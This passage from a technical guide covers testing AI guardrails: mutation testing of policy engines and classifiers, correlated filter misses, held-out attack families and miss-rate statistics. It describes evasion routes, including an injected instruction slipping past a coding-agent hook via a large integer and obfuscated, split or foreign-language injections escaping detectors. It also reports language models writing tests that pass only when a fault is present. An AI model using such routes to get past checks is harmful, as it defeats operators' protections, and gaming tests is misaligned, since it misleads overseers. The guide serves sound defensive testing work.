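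Under the strict setting, the hook refused the call without recording a decision. Under the default setting, it returned no verdict, added one to a count of unrecorded calls and left the decision to the coding agent's own permission checks. An injected instruction could therefore get a call past Oathpost by adding one large integer to the call's arguments. Shaw confirmed this on the hook alone, without a real coding agent, so it is unclear how often such a call would run.

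Oathpost's handwritten cases had missed the defect because none contained an integer that large.

The hook could not represent 1,188 of the 1,540 cases, or 77%. For 857 of them, the cause was the test software, which presented every tool in a generic form with no file path or web address. The other 331 were due to limits of the hook itself, such as having no place to state when a login expires. Shaw reports all 1,188 separately and doesn't count them as agreement. Most of the rules about destinations and delegated authority therefore remain untested at the hook and the gateway.

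The enforcement points can also agree on an outcome that the operator would not want. Suppose an operator restricts an agent to certain websites but sets up the gateway without destination rules. Calls then reach the central service with no destination, and it treats the website rule as not applicable and allows them. The wrapper and the hook produce the same result, so comparing the three points would not reveal that the restriction has no effect.

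Comparing decisions can also miss faults. Shaw made the gateway, proxy and hook drop an action's arguments before sending it to the central service. In 97 of the 217 affected cases, the outcome stayed the same because no rule depended on the missing arguments. Only comparing the request with the original action revealed the fault in those cases, and it could matter as soon as someone added a rule about those arguments.

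### What two policy engines missed

Oathpost's central service evaluates each policy with two separately written engines, one in Python and one in the policy language Rego. If the engines disagree about which rules failed, the service makes no decision. To measure how many faults this catches, Shaw made 350 mutants of the engines and the helper code they share, each with one small change. Seven gave no result, usually because the changed code would not load. The table shows what happened to the other 343.

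| Changed code | Mutants that loaded | Engines disagreed on some case | Survived every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rego engine | 173 | 121 (70%) | 45 (26%) |
| Python engine | 63 | 56 (89%) | 3 (5%) |
| Shared helpers | 107 | 51 (48%) | 38 (36%) |
| All | 343 | 228 (66%) | 86 (25%) |

Some surviving mutants don't change the engine's behaviour, so the share of real faults missed is at most 25%. Shaw thinks most of the surviving Rego mutants either don't change behaviour or change it only for inputs that no case contained.

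Both engines use the shared helpers for jobs such as interpreting network addresses and file paths, so a fault in a helper can give both the same wrong information. In five cases, the engines agreed on a wrong answer as a result, and the tests caught it only because a person had written down the right one. Seven other mutants changed only how Oathpost rewrites an action's arguments, for example to remove an access key. The live system doesn't compare those rewrites, so it would have kept running.

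The 1,360 generated cases raised the number of engine mutants detected only from 243 to 249. They were more useful at the interception points, where they exposed the large-integer defect. The handwritten cases had also tested the code at those points less thoroughly, missing 73 of its 149 mutants. One person wrote the system, the tests, the faults and the analysis, so these tests might be worse at catching faults written by other people.

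### The same action as JSON and as a shell command

Oathpost turns every action into a standard request before it applies the policy. A learned filter usually works from the action's text, which can differ between enforcement points. A tool gateway may receive a hotel booking as JSON, while a coding agent's hook receives the same booking as a shell command.

*ToolRosetta* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) tested 11 filters on recorded agent steps. A program rewrote the actions in these steps from JSON into Python and shell commands, then converted each result back to confirm that the tool and its arguments were unchanged. As in their translation study, Demirkiran and Ernstberger used changes in spacing as a baseline. The table shows how often seven of the filters blocked 868 harmless steps from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection.

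| Filter | Blocked as JSON | Change as a shell command (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Safiron | 16% | +47.1 |
| AgentDoG | 63% | +29.8 |
| ShieldAgent | 40% | +26.8 |
| TS-Guard | 8% | +21.2 |
| StepGuard | 4% | +0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | +2.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0.0 |

The first five are specialised filters for agents, and the shell form sharply increased over-blocking in four of them. The Python form had a smaller effect. General-purpose models changed much less with either form.

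Training on JSON actions does not by itself explain TS-Guard's result, because StepGuard had similar training and stayed stable. Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested only five specialised filters, so they could not tell which property made the difference. Safiron, AgentDoG and ShieldAgent normally judge whole plans or sequences of steps, so their high starting rates may partly reflect how the test used them.

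A 40-line parser that turned the rewritten actions back into JSON removed the effect. The parser worked because the researchers' program had produced those actions in a predictable form, and it would not handle arbitrary code written by an agent. The shop's developer should therefore test a filter on actions in the form the filter will receive, as well as on a JSON benchmark.

### Comparing Cedar with a formal model

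A disagreement is easier to interpret when the reference is simple enough to check. Amazon built such a reference for Cedar, its open-source language for rules about who may do what. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions of the software. Customers use the 15,693-line version written in Rust. The reference is a 1,673-line model in Lean, a language in which programmers can prove statements about their code.

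The team proved, for example, that the model denies a request if any "forbid" rule matches, even if other rules allow it. The proof applies only to the model, so the team also generates millions of policies and requests every day and checks that the Rust version gives the same answers as the model. These comparisons found 10 bugs, and property-based tests found another 11.

Someone still had to investigate each disagreement, because the model wasn't always right. In one case, it rejected "::", a valid way to write a network address, while the Rust version correctly accepted it. In another, the two versions measured text length in different units, and the developers removed the feature because it confused people.

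The results also depended on the generated inputs. One generator could make every line of the code run, but many of its policies tested only error handling. In another, 35.5% of the conditions were just "true" or "false". A new generator reduced that share to 9.7%. The validator, which checks policies for mistakes, also had a bug that made it run forever. Testing still missed this bug because an input that triggered it was very unlikely to be generated. The team found it while trying to prove that the validator always finishes.

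When a policy changes, Cedar can compare the old and new rules by proof instead of by sampling requests. Its software translates both sets into logic and searches for a request that one allows and the other denies. If none exists, the two sets are equivalent. *Cedar* (2024), the main paper on the language, suggests using this to check that reorganising a policy has not changed anyone's permissions. The shop could check a rewrite of its refund rules this way, but not an upgrade of its classifier.

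### Filters that are wrong together

Comparing systems exposes an error only if at least one of them gets the answer right. Filters with different names may have much in common. Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) note in *THINKGUARD* that Aegis Guard is a modified version of Llama Guard, and they trained their own filter, ThinkGuard, from Llama Guard 3. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) warns that models from different companies can also share training data, design choices or evaluation methods.

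Yang measured how often filters miss the same harmful actions. If two filters' errors were independent, the share missed by both would be the product of their separate miss rates. Two judges, based on Claude Haiku and Claude Opus, each missed 10.5% of the 560 harmful actions. They missed 5.2% in common, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. A set of 174 pattern rules missed 13.4%. The rules and the Opus judge missed 1.3% in common, close to the 1.4% expected under independence.

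A comparison exposes more of a filter's misses when the other filter shares fewer of them. The Opus judge missed 59 actions. The Haiku judge missed 29 of the same actions, so comparing the two judges would have exposed the other 30. The rules missed only seven of the 59, so comparing Opus with the rules would have exposed 52.

Yang also expresses the overlap as an equivalent number of independent filters:

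n = ln(P) / ln(g),

where P is the share of harmful actions that both filters miss and g is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates. Two filters with independent errors give n = 2. For the two Claude judges, n = ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) = 1.3, while for the rules and Opus it is 2.1. Using a judge from another company hardly helped. When Yang paired a DeepSeek judge with each of the other judges, n was between 1.26 and 1.43.

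Judges may share errors because they learned similar things or because some actions are hard for any judge, and Yang's data could not separate the two explanations. The rules missed 52.9% of the harmful actions in a set from an unfamiliar field, so they can't replace a judge. On another team's collection of dangerous code, the rules and judges shared more of their misses, though still fewer than the judges shared with one another. Nobody in these tests was trying to fool the filters, and an attacker could look for actions that get past both the rules and the judges.

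Even perfect agreement can be a warning sign. In one scenario in *Latent Safety Probes*, every pair of judges had a kappa of exactly 1, which the paper treats as a possible sign of shared error rather than proof that the labels are right. The shop's developer should have people read a random sample of the messages on which all the filters agree, both allowed and blocked. Otherwise nobody would notice that all three had blocked the polite complaint in Vietnamese.

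## Checking whether the tests would notice a broken filter

A filter may pass every test because it works, or because the tests are too weak to expose its faults. Mutation testing helps tell these two cases apart by running the tests on mutants, which are deliberately broken copies of the filter.

### Small faults as stand-ins for real ones

*Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978) proposed mutation testing to help programmers judge their test data. The method introduces faults using mutation operators, which are rules for changing a program. Common operators delete a statement, swap "and" with "or", or replace one comparison with another. Shaw used similar operators on Oathpost's policy engines. Software applies each operator wherever it fits, and each application makes one mutant.

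Suppose the shop's refund rule sends any amount above $100 to staff, and a mutant sends any amount of $100 or more. To kill the mutant, a probe has to reach the changed comparison and get a different result there, and a test has to check the decision that follows. A $5,000 refund reaches the comparison, but both versions send it to staff. The versions differ only on a refund of exactly $100, so the probe has to use that amount.

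Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test can kill them. If the shop pays refunds in whole cents, "more than $100" and "at least $100.01" are the same rule. No program can identify every equivalent mutant, so people usually have to examine the survivors. Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, cite estimates that 5% to 20% of mutants are equivalent. The score leaves them out:

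mutation score = killed mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants).

Mutation testing rests on two assumptions. The first is that programmers make small errors. In *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, Budd, DeMillo and colleagues assume that a competent programmer who understands the task writes a program that is at least close to correct. The second is the coupling effect, which DeMillo and colleagues describe as a tendency for tests that uncover simple errors to uncover much more complex ones too.

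For conventional software, there is good evidence that mutants can stand in for many real faults. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (Hill, 2026) cites a study by René Just and colleagues of 357 real faults in five programs. The study found that 73% of the faults were coupled to mutants from common operators, meaning that tests that killed those mutants also tended to expose the fault. But 17% were not coupled to any mutant, so tests with a perfect mutation score can still miss real faults.

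### Seven ways to break a guardrail

Researchers adapted mutation testing to security rules long before guardrails existed. *Mutation Analysis for Security* (2013) describes mutation operators for access-control policies, which state who may do what. The operators turn a permission into a prohibition or the reverse, replace one role with another, or add a rule to test what the system does when no existing rule applies.

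A guardrail needs operators that imitate mistakes in its own parts:

| Operator | Example at the shop | Mistake it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a rule | The pattern filter stops checking for card numbers | Someone removes a rule while tidying the list |
| Loosen a pattern so that it catches less | The card-number rule ignores numbers with hyphens | An edit meant to reduce false alarms goes too far |
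| Move a threshold | The classifier blocks at 0.9 instead of 0.8 | A new version scores messages on a different scale |
| Skip a normalisation step | Lookalike letters reach the rules unconverted | Someone puts the steps in the wrong order |
| Drop a language | Turkish messages bypass the classifier | A settings file lacks one language code |
| Truncate the input | The classifier reads only the first 512 tokens | The developer forgets to split long text |
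| Turn a failure into "allow" | A time-out counts as a safe verdict | A programmer wants the chat to keep working during faults |

Such mistakes do happen. Oathpost's hook, for instance, gave no verdict under its default settings when a JSON library rejected a large integer.

The tester should also make mutants that are too strict, for example by lowering the threshold to 0.6. If every mutant lets more through, a suite with no harmless probes can still get a perfect score.

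### Forty mutants of the shop's filters

Suppose the shop's developer has expanded the thirty handwritten probes to 200, including a refund of $101 and several replies that contain card numbers. The seven operators produce 40 mutants:

| Operator | Mutants | Equivalent | Killed | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a rule | 8 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Loosen a pattern | 7 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Move a threshold or limit | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
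| Skip a normalisation step | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Drop a language | 8 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| Truncate the input | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Turn a failure into "allow" | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 40 | 4 | 27 | 9 |

The score is 27 / (40 − 4) = 27/36, or 75%. The nine survivors are more useful than the score, because each one points to a missing test:

| Surviving mutant | Why every test passed | Test to add |
|---|---|---|
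| The rule for one injection phrase is missing | The classifier blocked the same probe | Check the pattern filter's own verdict |
| The card-number rule ignores hyphenated numbers | No test number has hyphens | A card number with hyphens |
| The classifier blocks at 0.9 | All harmful probes score above 0.95 | Harmful messages that score between 0.8 and 0.9 |
| The classifier blocks at 0.6 | All harmless probes score below 0.4 | Harmless look-alikes that score between 0.6 and 0.8 |
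| Lookalike letters stay unconverted in help articles | All probes with lookalike letters are chat messages | The same disguise in an article |
| Vietnamese messages bypass the classifier | All the Vietnamese probes are harmless | A harmful message in Vietnamese |
| Scanned segments no longer overlap | No injection crosses a boundary | An injection that does |
| A classifier time-out counts as "allow" | The classifier never timed out | Stop the classifier during a test |
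| An unreadable PDF counts as "allow" | Every test PDF opens normally | A damaged PDF |

To kill the time-out mutant reliably, the developer has to make the classifier fail on purpose and check that the message does not get through, because no message would do this through its wording alone.

The developer should count the mutant with the missing phrase rule as a survivor, not as equivalent. The classifier blocked this probe, but it may not catch that phrase in every message. Wrongly treating four of the nine survivors as equivalent would raise the score to 27/32, or 84%, without any new tests.

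Randomness can inflate the score too. Suppose one of the filters is a language-model judge that changes 2% of its verdicts from run to run. If each of the 200 probes runs once, an unmodified copy has a 98% chance of failing at least one test and counting as killed. Running each probe three times and taking the majority verdict reduces that chance to about 21%, assuming all the probes are equally unstable. The developer should therefore include a few unmodified copies among the mutants and check that they survive.

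Testing 40 mutants with 200 probes each takes 8,000 runs of the filter, but the developer can skip many of them. Changing the threshold doesn't change the classifier's scores, so a script can compute the new verdicts from stored scores. For a mutant of the refund policy, the developer needs to run only the refund probes.

### Permissions that the agents rarely used

The November study *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) applied the method to systems in which several agents share a job. One of its ten workflows is an airline's customer service. A first agent hands each customer to an agent that answers questions or to one that books seats. The question-answering agent must not change anyone's seat, and the software blocks it if it tries.

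Kahani and Bagherzadeh wrote 14 operators that change handoffs between agents, access to tools, restrictions on tools, and the agents' instructions. They ran 1,084 mutants, repeating every test three times and taking the majority result. For safety, they counted a mutant as killed only if an agent succeeded in calling a tool that the original workflow forbids. This happened with 177 mutants. They compared three small test suites, meant to represent common practice, with a full one:

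| Suite | What it tests | Changes in coordination caught (of 983) | Forbidden tool calls caught (of 177) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | A tenth of everything in the full suite | 49% | 40% |
| Task success | Each agent, and one tool for each agent that has any | 56% | 50% |
| Developer's quick check | Agents within two handoffs of the start, and their tools | 72% | 56% |
| Full | Every agent, allowed tool, handoff and forbidden agent-tool pair | 100% | 100% |

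The small suites missed between 78 and 106 of the 177 safety mutants. Most of their tests involve only permitted actions, so they catch a mutant that lets the question-answering agent change seats only if the agent happens to try it. The full suite includes instructions for that agent to change seats.

The full suite was bound to score 100%, because Kahani and Bagherzadeh counted a mutant as killable only if a test in that suite killed it. In 126 of the mutants, they gave an agent permission to use a forbidden tool, and in ten of those, no test led to a forbidden call. If all 126 were real faults, the full suite caught 116 of them, or 92%. The full suite was also several times larger than the others, so the table doesn't show how much of the gap a small suite of mostly forbidden pairs would close.

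The small suites caught only 19% to 28% of the mutants that delete a restriction. This result, one of the study's most prominent, is less alarming than it sounds because, by the paper's definition, deleting a restriction doesn't give the agent permission to use the tool, so the forbidden call still can't happen.

All the agents used GPT-4.1 mini, now an old model, and the same software framework. A model that attempts fewer forbidden actions might make these faults harder to find. Kahani and Bagherzadeh point out that if a model never attempted a forbidden action unprompted, the small suites would catch none of the safety mutants. The permission would still be wrong, and an injected instruction could later exploit it. The shop's developer can avoid depending on the model by using a script to send forbidden calls directly to the tool-call policy.

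### A verifier with 112 ways to refuse

Hill's own study, from August 2026, concerns a program that verifies published test results. The publisher bundles the results with the files behind them, and the verifier recalculates the headline numbers from those files. An outside engineer found that the verifier accepted a bundle with a false number if the evidence file was effectively empty, because it compared nothing and so found no mismatch. Hill accepted the engineer's fix and then found four more ways to get a false bundle accepted.

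To measure how much of the verifier was untested, Hill listed all 112 lines that record a reason for refusing a bundle. Hill deleted them one at a time and ran all the tests after each deletion. Every test still passed for 75 of the deletions. At least one test failed for the other 37, which gives a score of 37/112, or 33%.

The project also had 16 deliberately corrupted bundles to show that the verifier could refuse a bundle. Alone, they caught only ten of the 112 deletions. They could not have caught more than 16, because each bundle can reveal at most one deletion. If a bundle breaks two rules, the verifier still refuses it after either rule is deleted. As a guardrail's list of rules grows, a company that keeps one test for each past attack may have the same problem.

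Hill then repaired the four bugs and added a corrupted bundle for each. The score was almost unchanged at 39/119. The repairs had added seven refusals, and the tests caught the deletion of only two of them. The tests still caught 37 of the original 112 deletions.

Adding 75 tests, one for each of the original survivors, then raised the score to 112/119, or 94%. Further work raised it to 143/143. Most of that rise was inevitable, as Hill acknowledges, because a test written to fail when a particular line is removed will kill the mutant that lacks that line. For the shop's developer, a rise from 27/36 to 36/36 would likewise be a sign that the nine tests are in place. The improved suite's score on a new set of mutants would be a fairer measure of its quality.

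The score can also be wrong. One of Hill's runs scored 119/119 because two tests were already failing on the unmodified verifier, and the script counted a mutant as killed if any test failed. The script now stops unless the unmodified verifier passes every test.

Deleting refusals cannot reveal a check that nobody wrote. After the score reached 100%, the outside engineer found that the verifier accepted a bundle whose evidence was a link to a file elsewhere on the computer. The verifier had no line refusing such links, so there was nothing to delete. One of Hill's four earlier bugs was also a missing check.

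Hill wrote the verifier, the tests and the mutation software, so the 33% is weak evidence about other programs. The procedure should transfer easily to guardrails, though. The shop's developer could list every place where the pattern filter or the tool-call policy returns "block" and disable each one in turn. Hill's run of 143 mutants took under six minutes on one computer. The developer should repeat the run whenever the rules change, because Hill's score dropped from 100% to 97% when new refusals were added without enough tests.

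### Choosing the mutants

A high score means little if the mutants are easy to kill. *Mutation Analysis* (2022) warns about trivial mutants, which almost any test kills, and redundant ones, which are killed whenever some other mutant is. If the shop's developer added ten mutants that switch off the classifier, the score would rise from 27/36 (75%) to 37/46 (80%), but the tests would be no better. In *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) switched off five safety mechanisms, one at a time, in software that controls agents' actions, and their tests detected all five. They rightly describe the five as a selection and don't present the result as a general score.

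Language models can generate mutants that are harder for tests to detect. Kiele and colleagues gave models a short program and its tests, and asked for a faulty version that would still pass. They then used a larger set of tests to check whether the fault was real. On two collections of programming exercises, 88% and 79% of the attempts produced a real fault that the original tests missed. The figures were 12% and 23% when the models were not given the tests, and 4% and 6% for a conventional tool. Gaps were easy to find because each exercise had only about eight original tests in the first collection and three in the second. They would be harder to find in a guardrail tested with hundreds of probes, but the approach suits rules and policies written as code.

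Letting a model write the missing tests is riskier. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) found that models shown faulty code often write tests that pass only if the fault is present. In one example, the fault made an ordinary call to a scientific library raise an error, and the generated test required that error. If someone shows a model the shop's mutant with the 0.9 threshold, the model might write a test that requires the filter to let through a harmful message scoring 0.85. The expected verdict should come from the written policy.

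### Mutants of a trained classifier

Moving a classifier's threshold is easy, but it changes only the last step. To imitate a fault in what the classifier has learned, the tester can corrupt the training data and retrain, or alter the trained model's weights. For the shop, the tester could remove all the threats from the training examples, or label a tenth of the threats harmless, and then retrain. To alter the weights, the tester could add random noise to some of them or set the outputs of part of the network to zero.

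Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, compared both approaches with 86 real faults in other people's models. They had a faulty and a corrected version of each model, and made mutants from the corrected one. Training involves chance, so they trained each version five times. For every test input t, they calculated the share of copies that got it wrong when the corresponding correct model got it right. If M(t) is that share for the mutant and F(t) for the real fault, then

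coupling = Σ min(M(t), F(t)) / Σ M(t)

similarity = Σ min(M(t), F(t)) / Σ max(M(t), F(t)).

Coupling measures how far the inputs that expose the mutant also expose the real fault. Similarity also falls when the fault affects inputs that the mutant leaves alone. Take four probes with these shares:

| Probe | Mutant | Real fault | Smaller | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
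| B | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 3.0 |

The coupling is 1.2/2.0 = 0.6, and the similarity is 1.2/3.0 = 0.4. Probe D lowers only the similarity, because the real fault breaks that probe and the mutant doesn't.

Retrained mutants were more realistic than mutants with altered weights. They had the highest typical coupling for 56 of the 86 faults, though Ahmed and colleagues counted ties in their favor. They also had the highest typical similarity for 64 faults. Among the mutants with altered weights, those made by removing, adding or duplicating whole layers were the least realistic.

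Even the retrained mutants did not resemble real faults closely. Typical coupling was above 0.5 for most of the retraining operators and reached about 0.6 for the best, but typical similarity was only about 0.15 to 0.25. Both measures were lower for the 19 faults caused by bad training data. This matters for guardrails because missing or mislabelled examples are a likely cause of their failures.

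Retraining also takes longer than altering weights, by a factor of about 150 in one earlier comparison that Ahmed and colleagues cite. A company that buys its classifier usually can't do either, but it can wrap the classifier in a script that changes some verdicts, for example by allowing every message about weapons. Running the suite against the script shows whether any probe depends on the classifier blocking that category. The script can't reproduce a subtler fault, such as missing politely worded threats while catching most others.

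If the filter is a language model that reads a written policy, the developer can delete one sentence of the policy at a time and check whether any test fails. Changes to instructions can be hard to detect. In the multi-agent study, the small suites caught only 27% to 38% of the mutants in which an agent had lost its instructions.

There is little evidence for any of these learned mutants. None of the models in Ahmed's study was a guardrail, and many were small classifiers trained on standard collections of images or film reviews. The assumption about competent programmers also does not apply directly, because nobody writes a classifier's weights by hand. There seems to be no published comparison of guardrail mutants with real guardrail failures, so a score of 75% does not mean that a classifier's tests would catch 75% of its real faults. A surviving mutant is still useful. If the shop retrains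 its classifier without any examples of threats and every test still passes, the tests cannot show whether it recognises threats.

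## Estimating what the tests have not reached

The mutants and probes cover only the faults and kinds of attack that someone thought to include, but the shop's filters will also meet attacks that nobody on the team has imagined. The developer can leave some known attacks out of the classifier's training and then test how it handles them. The developer can also use statistics to estimate how many failures could remain after a given number of tests.

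### Hiding whole families of attack

Developers often train a classifier on a random nine-tenths of their labelled examples and test it on the rest. With attack data this test is usually too easy, because most examples closely resemble others in the collection. A stricter test uses a held-out family, an entire type or source of attack that the developer keeps out of training and tuning.

Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, ran both tests on the same kind of classifier. Most of the 5,441 artificial prompts in the data contained an office task and a quoted document, with a malicious or harmless instruction inside the document or after it. When Akhi set aside a random tenth of the training examples for testing, the classifier got every one right, but 70.1% of those test prompts began with the same 50 characters as one it was trained on.

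Akhi then kept three types of attack out of training: obfuscated text, such as base64 or reversed letters; instructions split into pieces for the model to reassemble; and attacks in other languages. These types made up 488 of the 811 attacks in the new test set. Accuracy fell to 75.5%, while blocking every prompt would have scored 66.0%.

The average combines very different results for different types of attack. In a repeat of the experiment, the classifier caught 88.1% of the split instructions but only 18.2% of the obfuscated ones. A different mix of the same attacks would have produced a very different average, so 75.5% is not a forecast for unknown attacks in general.

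Akhi next added 24 obfuscated and split attacks to the training data. On a test of those two types together with harmless prompts, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. Neither more training data of the old kinds nor a larger model had made a consistent difference. This looks like a cheap repair, but all 24 examples were malicious. Akhi therefore wrote 200 prompts with new encodings and layouts, half of them harmless, and measured how many the classifier judged correctly:

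| Prompts | Before adding the 24 examples | After |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, obfuscated | 23.3% | 96.0% |
| Harmless, obfuscated | 92.0% | 9.3% |
| Malicious, split | 96.0% | 100.0% |
| Harmless, split | 76.7% | 35.3% |

The classifier had learned to treat the encoding itself as a sign of attack. This would have looked like an improvement on a test set that contained only attacks, so a held-out family needs to include harmless inputs too. Once developers have trained on a family, it no longer measures performance on unfamiliar input, and they have to hold out another.

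A company that uses another developer's classifier cannot choose which attacks to withhold from training. ProtectAI v2, a free injection filter, caught all 300 obfuscated attacks in Akhi's test, but it may have been trained on similar ones. The company can run a fairer test with attacks that appeared after the filter's release.

### Leaving out one source at a time

Prompt collections also differ in style, and a classifier can learn the style instead of the attack. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much this inflates test results, using 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts and classifiers that take the internal states of four open language models as input.

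In ordinary cross-validation, the tester mixes all the data, divides it into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, then repeats this until each part has been used for testing. Fomin compared this with leave-one-dataset-out testing, which trains on every dataset except one and tests on the one left out. The leave-one-dataset-out testing took 17 rounds after Fomin merged two closely related datasets.

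The comparison uses AUC, which stands for "area under the curve". The curve shows the share of attacks caught against the share of harmless messages blocked at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that the classifier scores a random attack above a random harmless message:

AUC = P(score of an attack > score of a harmless message).

Suppose two attacks score 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless messages score 0.5 and 0.1. The attack scores higher in three of the four pairs of an attack and a harmless message, so the AUC is 0.75. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

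| Model whose states the classifier reads | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, leave-one-dataset-out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin reports that cross-validation overstated AUC by 8.0 to 16.5 points, although the two scores given for the smallest model differ by 16.9. For the Llama classifier, the chance of ranking a negative example above a positive one rose from one in 250 under cross-validation to about one in 11 in the other evaluation.

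One likely reason for the gap is that 11 of the 17 datasets contain only attacks or only harmless text, so a classifier can label a prompt correctly by recognising which dataset it came from. A separate classifier, given the same internal states, identified a prompt's dataset 89.1% of the time. However, removing 14 features that looked like such shortcuts barely changed the AUC, and Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. Seven standard remedies failed to close it.

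Testing on unseen harmless sources matters as much as testing on unseen attacks. The Llama classifier wrongly flagged 0.8% of a test set of emails from the energy company Enron when it had trained on other emails from the same collection, and 17.4% when it had trained on none of them. Results for a single source can also depend heavily on the model. When InjecAgent, a set of injections in tool responses, was left out of training, the Llama classifier caught 98.9% of the injections and the smallest Qwen classifier caught none.

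The AUC figures pool scores from 17 separately trained classifiers, so part of the drop may come from differences in the classifiers' score scales. But accuracy on individual datasets, which involves no pooling, also fell by up to 25.4 points. If several datasets were built by similar methods, leaving one out may still be too easy a test.

AUC also ignores the threshold, which a working filter has to fix in advance. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) set the thresholds of three published injection filters so that each would block 1% of the harmless prompts in one dataset. At those thresholds, the filters' miss rates on other kinds of attack ranged from 1% to 97%.

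Biswas also measured how confident the filters were when they missed an attack. If p is the filter's estimate of the probability that a message is an attack, then

severity = average of (1 − p) over the missed attacks.

Severity was between 0.99 and 1.00 throughout, which suggests that having a person review borderline messages would have caught few of the misses. A very low threshold alone would push severity towards 1, because every missed attack must score below the threshold. But another of Biswas's measures, which doesn't depend on the threshold, shows that Prompt Guard 2 gave 60 harmful indirect injections an average attack probability of only about 9%.

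Someone choosing between filters should withhold several families. Akinrele and Gowda (2026) found in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* that the best detector changed between test sets, and that a simple word-based model remained competitive with larger language models on one of the harder sets.

### Harmless messages that resemble attacks

A high F1, the measure that combines precision and recall, can hide severe over-blocking. Written in terms of counts, it is

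F1 = 2 × attacks caught / (2 × attacks caught + attacks missed + harmless messages blocked).

The F1 formula does not count the harmless messages that a filter correctly allows. In Akhi's held-out test, the classifier caught 533 attacks, missed 278 and blocked 24 of 418 harmless prompts, for an F1 of 1,066 / 1,368 = 0.78. A filter that blocked all 1,229 prompts would have scored higher, at 1,622 / 2,040 = 0.80.

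Shire and Kim (2026) tested injection detectors on both kinds of error in *PIDS-Bench*. The best of the three detectors they trained had an F1 of 0.988 on ordinary test data and blocked 1.2% of the harmless prompts. But it blocked 31.4% of another 872 harmless prompts, which they chose from three public collections because they mention security, instructions or the behaviour of AI models. The simplest detector rated a request for help making a legal-research assistant resist hijacking as a probable attack.

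Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because the best detector gave about a third of its difficult harmless prompts a score of 0.9 or more. Shire and Kim tried every threshold for all three detectors, and no threshold kept F1 at 0.95 or above while blocking at most 10% of the 872 prompts.

They also tried adding 419 harmless, security-related examples to the training data. The table shows how many harmless test prompts the best detector blocked before and after.

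| Source of the harmless test prompts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 600 that the researchers had written for the benchmark | 48.1% | 0.1% |
| 872 from public collections | 31.4% | 31.0% |

The extra examples resembled the researchers' own prompts, and the improvement barely extended to prompts written by other people. If the researchers had tested only on their own prompts, the problem would have seemed solved.

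The shop's customers presumably say little about AI security, so the 31.4% does not predict the shop's over-blocking rate. Over-blocking on this scale is also avoidable, since ProtectAI v2 blocked only 8.3% of the same 872 prompts, though it missed 14% of the ordinary attacks.

Even a low rate of over-blocking can be a problem when attacks are rare. Shire and Kim calculated what share of their best detector's blocks would be correct on ordinary traffic. If one message in ten is an injection, the share is 89%. At one in 100 it falls to 43%, and at one in 1,000 to 7%, or about 13 harmless messages blocked for every attack blocked. The shop's developer therefore needs to know roughly how often the shop is attacked before deciding whether a filter's error rates are acceptable.

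### What a run without misses can establish

Suppose the shop's classifier blocks all of 300 harmful messages, chosen independently and at random from the attacks it will face. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%.

If the true miss rate were above about 1%, 300 tests would produce no misses less than 5% of the time. This is what "95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 1%" means. A single miss in the 300 tests would raise the bound to about 1.6%. For any other number of tests with no misses, the bound is about three divided by the number of tests.

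The shop's first 30 probes included 20 harmful messages and articles. The developer did not pick these 20 at random, but even if they had been a random sample, blocking all of them would not rule out a miss rate of 14%.

An attacker can use the same formula. Against a filter with a miss rate of 1%, the chance that at least one of 300 independent attempts gets through is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95%.

So even after 300 clean tests, an attacker with 300 attempts might still be almost certain to get past the filter. Keeping that attacker's chance of success to 5% would require a miss rate below about 0.017%, and confirming such a rate with 95% confidence would take roughly 17,500 clean tests. Even that may not be enough, because real attackers learn from each failure and don't choose their next attempt at random.

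### Why variants of one message count for less

These calculations require independent tests, meaning that the result of one does not help predict the result of another. Variants of the same seed are rarely independent. If the classifier blocks a threat, it will probably block the same threat with a comma removed. Twenty variants of each of 15 threats give 300 results, but these may contain little more information than 15 results from unrelated threats.

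A rough correction from survey statistics is

effective number of tests = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of tests, m is the number of variants per seed, and ρ measures how alike the verdicts on one seed's variants are. If ρ is 0, the variants behave like unrelated messages, and if it is 1, they all get the same verdict. With ρ at 0.5, the 300 tests are worth 300 / 10.5, or about 29, and a clean run shows only that the miss rate is at most about 10%. With ρ at 1, they are worth 15 and the bound is 18%.

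The developer has to estimate ρ from an earlier run that had some misses, because a run without misses has no differences to measure. When the budget is limited, new seeds usually add more information than new variants of old seeds.

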